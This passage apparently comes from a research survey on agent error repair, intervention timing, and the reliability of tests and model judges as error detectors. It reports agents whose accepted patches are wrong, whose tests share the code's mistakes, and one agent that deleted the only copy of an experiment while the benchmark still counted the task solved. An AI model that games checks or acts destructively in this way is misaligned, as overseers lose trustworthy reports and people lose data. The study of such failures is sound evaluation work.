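| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, Web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer unrepaired per run, because it made fewer errors. On the tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, they repaired 43.8%, 64.4% and 52.7% of their errors, in the order of the table, so the gap between the two Claude models is not due to different tasks. The low figure for Web tasks is harder to interpret because it comes from a single agent and the records contain no screenshots, so the annotators may have been unable to confirm some repairs.

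Most repairs were quick. The median time from an error's onset to recovery was two steps on desktop tasks and three on Web tasks, though the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. The better desktop agents repaired more errors but did not typically repair them faster, since all three agents had a median of two steps on shared tasks.

Other studies report much lower repair rates. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to find the errors in runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model. Qwen3-8B later corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that contained any. *ReflectPO* counts wrong steps, so an unrepaired error that leads to ten wrong steps counts ten times, whereas *When to Intervene?* would count repeated failed attempts to fix one error as a single error.

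*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested 12 models on 129 errors that agents had made in simulated services and applications. Each model took over immediately after the error, usually with another model's history. Without help, the models corrected 2% of the errors. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21% of the 75 errors it was tested on.

Differences in the kinds of error counted probably explain much of the difference from 54.8%. *SecondChance* includes only errors that changed stored data and still needed repair, and many of these are silent. For instance, switching on roaming for the wrong phone line returns a success message. Desktop runs also include wrong clicks and typing in the wrong field, which are often visible on the next screen. A repair rate for "agent errors" therefore means little without a description of the errors.

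### Repair and task success

*When to Intervene?* also compares task success across 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% of those where they repaired only some, and 20.6% of those where they repaired none.

Partial repair may still be useful. A run needs at least two errors to count as partly repaired, so that group probably contains harder tasks. The 60% figure has the same problem, since easy tasks may make both repair and success more likely.

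A fifth of the runs with no repairs still succeeded, so an unrepaired error does not always make the task fail. But a task's success test can miss the damage. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal applications, Dokme and colleagues found that 40 of 84 successful runs still contained the original error, and some of these had left a duplicate payment in place.

### Calculating the chance of repair at each age

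Repair times alone do not show whether an error becomes less likely to be repaired as it gets older. That requires the hazard of repair, the share of errors still open at a given age that the agent repairs at the next step:

hazard at age a = errors repaired at age a / errors still open and under observation at age a

If a run ends before an error is repaired, the error stays in the denominator until the run ends and then drops out. Statisticians call such an error censored. The table shows what happens to 100 invented errors.

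| Steps since onset | Open errors | Repaired | Run ended first | Hazard of repair | Repaired errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 70 | 14 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The agent repairs 54 of the errors, with a median time of two steps, much like the real desktop agents. The true hazard is 0.20 at every age. The last column includes only the repaired errors. Its apparent hazard rises to 1 because every error in that group was repaired by step 5.

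This calculation assumes that if the runs that ended had continued, their errors would have been as likely to be repaired as the others. That is reasonable if a step limit stopped the run, but not if the agent declared the task finished, since an agent that hasn't noticed its error is more likely to stop. An ending of the second kind is better treated as a loss that competes with repair. If all the endings in the table were losses, coverage would be 54%. If they all came from a step limit, the agent would have repaired 67% of the errors within five steps had the runs continued.

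The published figures for desktop tasks allow a rough check. Since the median was two steps, agents repaired at least 27% of all errors within two steps, which implies a hazard of at least 0.15 per step. At that rate they would have repaired 80% of the remaining errors within ten more steps, but they repaired at most 38%. Either the hazard falls as an error ages or many runs ended soon after the error. Determining which would require knowing how many steps each unrepaired error was open before its run ended.

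### Mixed errors or growing damage

A falling hazard would still not prove that errors become harder to repair, because a mix of easy and hard errors can produce the same decline, as it did for detection in the first section. The table applies that example to repair. Half of all errors have a constant 50% chance of being repaired at each step, and the other half have a constant 2% chance.

| Steps since onset | Share of open errors that are hard | Pooled hazard of repair |
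|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 66% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.05 |

The pooled hazard falls by four fifths, although no single error has become harder to repair. The repair times would look the same if all errors were alike and damage lowered each one's chance of repair from 0.26 to 0.05.

Wang and colleagues cite an older result from the coding agent SWE-agent, in which 90.5% of GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. A failed edit may make the next one harder, or edits that fail once may have been hard from the start.

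*When to Intervene?* reports that after an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but 47.5% of errors of other types. The researchers suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. A mixture of easy and hard error types could produce the same pattern without any learning, because an error that was repaired once is probably of an easy type. If each type in the invented mixture kept its chance of repair, then within ten steps agents would repair 59% of all errors, but 87% of errors whose type they had already repaired that quickly.

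The researchers also found that 63.5% of later repairs took no more steps than the earlier one. The figure would be 67% if the two repair times were independent and each repair had a 50% chance of ending at each step, so this is not evidence that repair got faster.

Restarting agents at different numbers of steps after an error gives better evidence that the damage grows. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, located the decisive mistakes in failed desktop runs. They removed unrelated earlier mistakes, replayed each run to a point up to five steps after the error, and let another agent take over. The table gives the share of tasks completed by three of the agents they tested.

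| Steps since the error | GPT 5.1 | Qwen3-VL-Plus | UI-TARS1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.4% | 55.1% | 39.6% |
| 1 | 16.5% | 46.1% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 36.9% | 27.8% |
| 5 | 11.2% | 33.5% | 23.3% |

This decline cannot be due to easy errors dropping out, because every error came from a failed run. Bu and colleagues suggest that it happens because the computer's state moves further from the goal and the misleading history affects later decisions. Hu and colleagues tested longer delays and report that agents recovered unaided in five of 247 attempts after 20 steps and in none of 180 after 25 steps. They had also restarted those 180 runs after 20 steps, so a change of tasks did not cause the drop, but the recovery rate was already so low that it could fall little further.

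There is also direct evidence that errors differ from the start. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 runs state by state to find when repair became impossible. Locating that moment exactly required a working fix just before an action and proof that no fix existed just after it. They had both in nine runs, and each time the action was the error itself. In another 14 runs, the error was still fixable at the end. So none of these 23 errors was fixable at first and became unfixable later in the run.

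Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Some errors are hard or impossible to repair from the first step, and delay makes many of the others less likely to be repaired, even while they can still be fixed.

An experiment could measure the two effects separately. Researchers would save the state at the onset of every error. For each error still open at step 5, they would save the state again and restart the agent many times from both points. In the invented mixture, the average chance of repair at the next step would be 0.05 from either point. If all errors were alike and damage had caused the decline, the chance would be 0.26 from the onset and 0.05 from step 5. Repeated restarts from the onset would also show how much errors differ.

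### Waiting or intervening

When an error is detected, a monitor can intervene or give the agent time to repair it. *When to Intervene?* tested whether a model could predict at onset which errors the agent would repair. The model, ReCoF, was given the task and up to five steps of the run, ending with the error. Its published scores imply that its predictions were correct for about 75% of 238 desktop errors. Always predicting a repair would have been correct for 61%, and asking a language model directly was correct for 71%. ReCoF predicted no repair for about 69% of the errors that stayed unrepaired and 21% of those the agents repaired.

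Even this modest accuracy could be useful. Suppose an intervention fixes 30% of the errors that would otherwise persist but prevents 20% of the repairs the agent would have made. Intervening after every desktop error would raise the share repaired by 2.6 percentage points, while intervening only when ReCoF raised a flag would raise it by about 7 points. The 30% and 20% are invented, because the researchers did not test any interventions. They also gave ReCoF the step that contained the error, which a real monitor would have to identify.

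Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured both effects of intervening. A small model predicted whether a run would fail. If it raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Let f be the failure rate without intervention, u the share of failing runs that intervention rescues, and v the share of successful runs that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

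f·u − (1 − f)·v

so intervention helps only if f is greater than v/(u + v).

On simulated household tasks, an agent based on Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time in a pilot test. Intervention turned about 12% of the failing runs into successes and about 56% of the successful runs into failures, so it would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time without it. The warnings therefore helped slightly, raising the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6% in the full test. On question-answering tasks, an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without intervention and at most 38.5% of the time with it. Poor prediction does not explain this drop, since the predictor's overall AUROC was 0.94, and Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect predictions would have added only four to eight points.

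Waiting also sorts errors, because the easy ones disappear. This example uses the same invented mixture, with an intervention that has a 70% chance of repairing any open error. If it fails, the error is permanent. The next table gives the share of errors repaired for two risks of lock-in.

| Steps waited before intervening | 2% risk of lock-in per step | 10% risk of lock-in per step |
|---|---|---|
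| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 76% | 71% |
| 2 | 79% | 70% |
| 5 | 81% | 64% |
| 10 | 80% | 57% |
| Never intervene | 73% | 50% |

A simple rule gives the best waiting time. Let r be the current chance that the agent repairs the error at the next step, b the risk of lock-in, and i the chance that an intervention works. Intervening now succeeds with probability i. Waiting one step and then intervening succeeds with probability r + (1 − r − b)i. Waiting is therefore better as long as

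r(1 − i) > b·i

With i = 0.7 and b = 0.02, the monitor should wait while r is above 0.047, which is true for the first five steps. With b = 0.10, the threshold rises to 0.23, and r is above it only for the first step.

This rule assumes that an intervention works equally well at any error age. If damage makes late interventions less effective, the monitor should act sooner. When to intervene therefore depends on why the repair rate falls. In a pure mixture, waiting shows which errors need intervention without making them worse, but if damage is growing, waiting also makes the intervention less effective.

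The rule also gives longer waits when the available help is weak. In *SecondChance*, telling models that an earlier action was wrong, or which action it was, left the overall correction rate at about 2%. A repair plan raised it to 11%. GPT-6.1-sol made better use of partial information. On telecom and banking tasks, it corrected 24% of errors without help, 29% when told that an earlier action was wrong, 37% when told which one, and 42% with a repair plan. The researchers had already studied each error and tested possible fixes, but a monitor would have to work out a plan itself.

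In 11% of the runs that had a repair plan and where the agent corrected the error, it later undid the correction at least once. A monitor should therefore keep checking after a repair.

Where the system can restore an earlier state exactly, returning to just before the error may work better than advice. Bang and colleagues deliberately induced errors in their main experiment, but also tested this approach on 83 natural failures by the desktop agent EvoCUA-32B. Resuming one step before the error succeeded more often than restarting the task, especially when only a few retries were allowed.

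## Measurements of tests, error messages and model judges as detectors

An agent can learn of its own error from a failing test, an error message or another model that reviews its work. Each of these detectors has a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and a delay. The hit rate, or detection coverage, is the share of errors that set off the detector. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that sets it off. A hit rate means little on its own, because a detector that rejected everything would have a hit rate of 100%. A simple measure of quality is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

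### Feedback from tests and error messages

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 agent runs: 1,851 on terminal tasks, 565 on software engineering and 102 on biological data analysis. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run, meaning the earliest decision that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from a solution. The agent still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake, and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed only about one mistake in seven.

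These averages mostly reflect the terminal tasks. On software tasks, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task in 72% of runs with a mistake. On terminal tasks, which the paper calls computer use, agents noticed more of their mistakes but solved the task in only 19% of runs with a mistake.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software engineering, a failing test or a traceback (the report a program prints when it crashes) can reveal an error that the agent's reasoning missed, and a passing test can confirm the fix. Terminal tasks provide less of this feedback. The explanation is plausible, but the study compared different tasks rather than the same tasks with and without feedback. Within both domains, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as those that did not. If tests help mainly by alerting agents to mistakes,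 agents that notice should recover more often, unless agents often respond to a failing test without acknowledging a mistake.

A step was also 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. The error rates were 40.4% and 3.0% in software runs, and 58.1% and 5.3% in terminal runs. Hard tasks, where any step is more likely to be wrong, may explain some of this difference. Either way, estimating q, the chance that a clean run acquires an error, from all wrong steps would count many errors more than once. In terminal runs, about 11% of all steps were wrong, roughly twice the rate after a correct step.

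Cuadron and Gupta (2026) test feedback more directly in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They gave ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 chains of 20 programming requests. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked every request, but the agents did not see the results. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains.

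When a request left tests failing, agents repaired 8–30% of these failures during the next request, depending on the model. A single message that verification had failed, with one round to fix the problem, raised the repaired share to 28–60%. Restarting from the same code without the message did not help, so the gain came from the information in the message. With a message after every failed request, agents completed 59% of the chains.

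More specific messages worked better. For two models, repeating the bare message for up to eight rounds raised the repair rate for failed requests from 30% to between 54% and 59%. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. This agrees with the desktop experiments by Hu and colleagues, in which agents gained more from learning where an error was than from learning that one existed.

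In the same study, when a mistake was still undetected at the next request, that request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same request on the developers' own code. When the mistake had been repaired first, the next request failed no more often than on code that had never been wrong.

### Model judges

Rahman and colleagues also asked six large models to read complete runs and name the first mistake. The best judge picked the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. Accepting answers within three steps raised the best results to 49% and 54%. Judges that read only complete runs also detect mistakes late, because a run continues after its first mistake for an average of about 10 steps on software tasks and about 22 on terminal tasks. Reading unfinished runs would shorten this delay, but the monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested this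 way seldom gave a warning before lock-in.

Judging only whether a run had failed was easier, but the judges raised many false alarms. The table gives rates for four judges, calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Hit rate, software | False-alarm rate, software | Hit rate, terminal | False-alarm rate, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 34% | 93% | 58% |
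| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 98% | 80% |

The paper summarises these results with the F1 score, which combines the hit rate with precision (the share of alarms that are correct). Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on terminal tasks, at 88%. But three quarters of the terminal runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored 86%.

The researchers then trained Scout, a verifier with only 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs with a label for every step. Most steps are correct, so a verifier can do well on average by accepting every step. For failed runs, part of the training reward was therefore the share of correct steps that Scout accepted multiplied by the share of wrong steps that it caught, which is zero for a verifier that accepts everything.

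Scout reportedly locates mistakes better than the large judges, but the published scores come from a different use, in which an agent attempts a task several times and Scout picks the best attempt. On Terminal-Bench, this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on software tasks, where the rate rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, and on biological data, a domain absent from Scout's training, where it rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. When Gemini 3 Flash chose instead, the software result was 77.4%, three tasks in 500 lower. Choosing among finished attempts also avoids the problem of delay, because nobody has to repair the bad ones, but it would not help if a bad attempt had already sent an email or deleted a file.

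Newer models are not clearly better judges of code. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones. Seven of the models, including all four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct code. No model's rejection rate for wrong code exceeded its rejection rate for correct code by more than 15 percentage points.

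A judge's performance depends heavily on what it sees and what it has to look for. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in a simulated support desk, including four types that did not change the agent's final reply. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34–76% of these faults. The reply was the same as in the fault-free run, so the judge could not have detected the faults, and its flags were false alarms that happened to coincide with them. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 fault-free runs. The faults were artificial and the setting was simple, but the comparison shows why a study of judges should include a fault-free copy of each run.

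In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) used such pairs to test six open-weight judges on 416 planted clinical errors. The judges' score for telling unsafe actions from correct ones rose by 0.39 when they were shown the health-record system's responses, and it reached 0.75 with the full trajectory. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered the detection of misreported clinical values by 0.18, perhaps because an agent's explanation can make a wrong value seem justified.

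A judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so results for one agent may not apply to another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically. The coverage of hardware detectors likewise changes with the mix of faults.

### Line coverage and mutation scores

Line coverage, one common measure of how thorough a test suite is, is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Suppose a function takes 10% off a price, and its only test checks that the result is positive. The test runs every line, so line coverage is 100%, but the test would still pass if the function took off 20% by mistake.

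A mutation score is closer to a hit rate. A tool makes altered copies of the program, called mutants, each with a small change such as a plus sign replaced by a minus sign. The score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. This is fault injection for software, and it has the same weaknesses as the hardware experiments. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them, and the others may be easier to detect than real mistakes.

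Both measures also fail to account for missing code. If an agent leaves out refund handling, there is no refund code to run or alter, so a suite with no refund test can still get a perfect score. Even an accurate hit rate would not equal the coverage factor, c, which also requires that the fault be detected in time and then repaired.

In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026), sets of three randomly chosen tests caught 91.3% of wrong programs, nearly all of which were mutants. Sets of three chosen for poor detection caught 62.0%. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites Paul and Holmes's study of ten Java libraries, which found that the tests never checked a substantial share of the documented behaviour. Most of these gaps were in code with high line coverage and often high mutation scores.

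### Wrong patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. The agent submits a patch (a proposed code change), and the benchmark accepts it if it passes the project's tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that experts reviewed. Several studies have checked whether the accepted patches are correct.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,041 accepted patches from 30 leading agents and used GPT-5 to write stronger tests. GPT-5 first wrote tests for unusual cases, using the developers' fix as a guide. It then added tests for relevant lines of code that no test had run. Finally, it wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to reject them.

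The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the accepted patches, or 19.8%, and lowered the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the code had to convert a database password to text before using it. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

| Tests added | Tasks where a previously accepted patch failed | Average fall in agents' scores |
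|---|---|---|
| Unusual cases | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Unusual cases and uncovered lines | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Unusual cases, uncovered lines and wrong patches | 251 | 14.6 points |

Running more lines of code therefore added little, while tests aimed at specific wrong patches added over three times as much. Of 100 newly rejected patches sampled, 47 had logic errors and 35 were incomplete fixes.

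These counts give a rough hit rate for the original tests. If all 30 agents attempted all 500 tasks, they submitted 15,000 patches and the original tests rejected 3,959. Adding the 2,184 wrong patches that those tests accepted gives 6,143 wrong patches, so the hit rate was about 64%. It would be lower if the tests also accepted wrong patches that remain undiscovered, or if they rejected some correct ones. If a quarter of the 3,959 rejected patches were correct, the hit rate would be about 58%.

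The earlier *UTBoost* (2025) also added tests to SWE-bench, but according to Yu and colleagues, those tests rejected only 105 of the 11,041 accepted patches. The same calculation would give the original tests a hit rate of 97%. As with the processor faults at Meta and Google, a less thorough search for missed faults makes a detector look better.

Some wrong patches fix the reported problem but break something else. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that faulty extra changes account for 36.4% of the patches it judged certainly wrong. A test of the requested fix may never run the code that such a change affects. Tests can also pass despite damage outside the code. In one run from the study by Rahman and colleagues, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of an experiment, and the benchmark still counted the task as solved.

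Adding one well-chosen test can greatly improve detection. *Accepted but Wrong* covers repairs to programs after an update to the software they depend on. Tests with typical inputs accepted 41% of the possible wrong repairs, and adding one unusual input, based on the update's release notes, reduced this to 6.5%. When models wrote whole programs, the extra input cut the share of wrong programs accepted from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for the stronger GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna made few errors, so its estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that a test suite can detect a smaller share of errors as agents improve, because the remaining errors are harder to detect.

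### Tests with the same mistake as the code

An agent that misunderstands a task can write wrong code and then a test that expects the wrong answer. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models and three sets of programming tasks. For each task they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest existing tests. The same model then wrote new tests, either from the task description alone or in a conversation that already contained the faulty program. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

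Tests written from the description detected 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the code. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to expose. Average line coverage was between 95% and 99% in both cases, so it did not reflect the difference in detection. Asking the models to reason step by step before writing tests did not remove the effect of seeing the code.

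The problem seems to be mainly in the expected answers. For most of the models, tests written from the description used inputs that exposed the fault less often, but they detected more faults because more of their expected answers were right. *Coding Triangle* (2025) supports this explanation. When models supplied both the inputs and the expected answers, their code passed up to 40% more often than on the official tests, but the difference was at most 5% when correct programs supplied the answers.

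Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that a model's own tests were no worse than other models' tests at rejecting its wrong repairs when the expected outputs came from an independent source. In their main experiment, models wrote test inputs before attempting a repair, and the old version of the program supplied the correct outputs. The comparison covers only 21 tasks, but together these results suggest that using an independent source for the expected outputs matters more than using a different model to choose the inputs.

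Agents often write tests that print values without checking them. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. The agents' test files contained more statements that printed a value for the agent to read than statements that compared a value with an expected one. A test that only prints a value detects an error only if the agent recognises the value as wrong.

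Writing more tests did not clearly help the agents solve more tasks. GPT-5.2 seldom wrote test files under its usual instructions and solved 359 of the 500 tasks. It solved the same number when the researchers asked it to write test files. When they discouraged new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and DeepSeek v3.2 solved nine fewer, but these differences could be due to chance. All the agents could still run the projects' existing tests, so these results do not measure the value of testing in general.

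Cuadron and Gupta found that newer agents submit their work once their own tests pass, although passing barely lowers the chance that the work is wrong.

### False alarms from tests

Some tests reject correct code because they require details missing from the task description. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests enforced one implementation. One test imported a function called get_annotation, so it rejected any solution that used another name. The rate of flawed tasks is probably lower across all 500 tasks in the benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that its model often failed.

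A test suite can be too strict in one respect and too lenient in another. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Many have overly strict tests, but in 9.4% of all tasks, human reviewers said the main problem was tests that checked too little. Strengthening a suite can also make it too strict. Yu and colleagues had to correct their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because they demanded unnecessary details.

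Flaky tests, which sometimes fail although the code has not changed, are a different source of false alarms. A slow network connection can cause such a failure, for instance. Even if each of 1,000 tests fails by chance only once in 10,000 runs, about 9.5% of runs of the whole suite will raise a false alarm. Rerunning a failed test usually exposes a flake, but it does not expose an overly strict test, which will fail every time.

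As with the monitor of unfinished runs, most alarms are false when errors are rare. If 5% of an agent's submissions contain an error, and a test suite has a hit rate of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, only a quarter of its alarms are correct.

False alarms may not matter much if the agent can recheck its work without damaging it. Cuadron and Gupta told agents at random that correct work had failed, and the work still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed chains or projects by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half of the correct submissions removed most of the benefit of the true alarms. At that rate, 20 requests would lead to about ten unnecessary repairs, and if each has a 2% chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one breakage is 18%. These false alarms did far less harm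 than the mid-run interventions that Vasudev and colleagues tested, perhaps because the agents were rechecking finished work.

### Stronger tests or more frequent tests

Frequent testing shortens the delay before detection but cannot find an error that the tests miss every time. Suppose that each error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreparable, and that the agent runs its test suite after every T steps. The suite can detect a share h of errors and always misses the rest. If errors are equally likely at each step, the share that is still repairable at the next test run is

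S = (1 − 0.95^T) / (0.05T)

The share of errors that the suite detects in time is h × S. The table uses three values of h: 0.25, the rate in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues for tests written from the task description; 0.64, the estimate for SWE-bench Verified; and 0.90, an invented value for a stronger suite.

| Steps between test runs | Still repairable at the next run | Detected in time, h = 0.25 | Detected in time, h = 0.64 | Detected in time, h = 0.90 |
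|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 23% | 58% | 81% |
| 10 | 80% | 20% | 51% | 72% |
| 20 | 64% | 16% | 41% | 58% |
| 40 | 44% | 11% | 28% | 39% |

Running tests every ten steps is realistic, since the counts published by Chen, Peng and colleagues imply that three of their agents ran their own tests about once every 8 to 15 steps. At a ten-step interval, the suite with h = 0.64 detects 51% of errors in time. Running it after every step would raise this to 64%, while a perfect suite run every ten steps would detect 80%. The agent would therefore gain more from stronger tests than from more frequent ones. This reverses when the interval exceeds about 20 steps, or about 79 steps for a suite with h = 0.25.

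A suite with h = 0.64 that runs after every step would realistically detect 64% of errors in time, because most tests give the same result each time they run on the same code. The figure would be 97% if the suite missed errors at random, as one version of the inspection-delay formula assumes, because the next run would probably catch an error that one run missed. Testing after every step is also impractical when a change takes several steps, since half-finished code often fails tests that the finished code will pass.

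An error detected in time must still be repaired. If the agent repairs half of the errors its tests detect, which is within the range Cuadron and Gupta observed after a warning, coverage is only 0.26 with h = 0.64 and tests run every ten steps. Raising h to 1 would increase coverage to 0.40, and repairing every detected error instead would increase it to 0.51.
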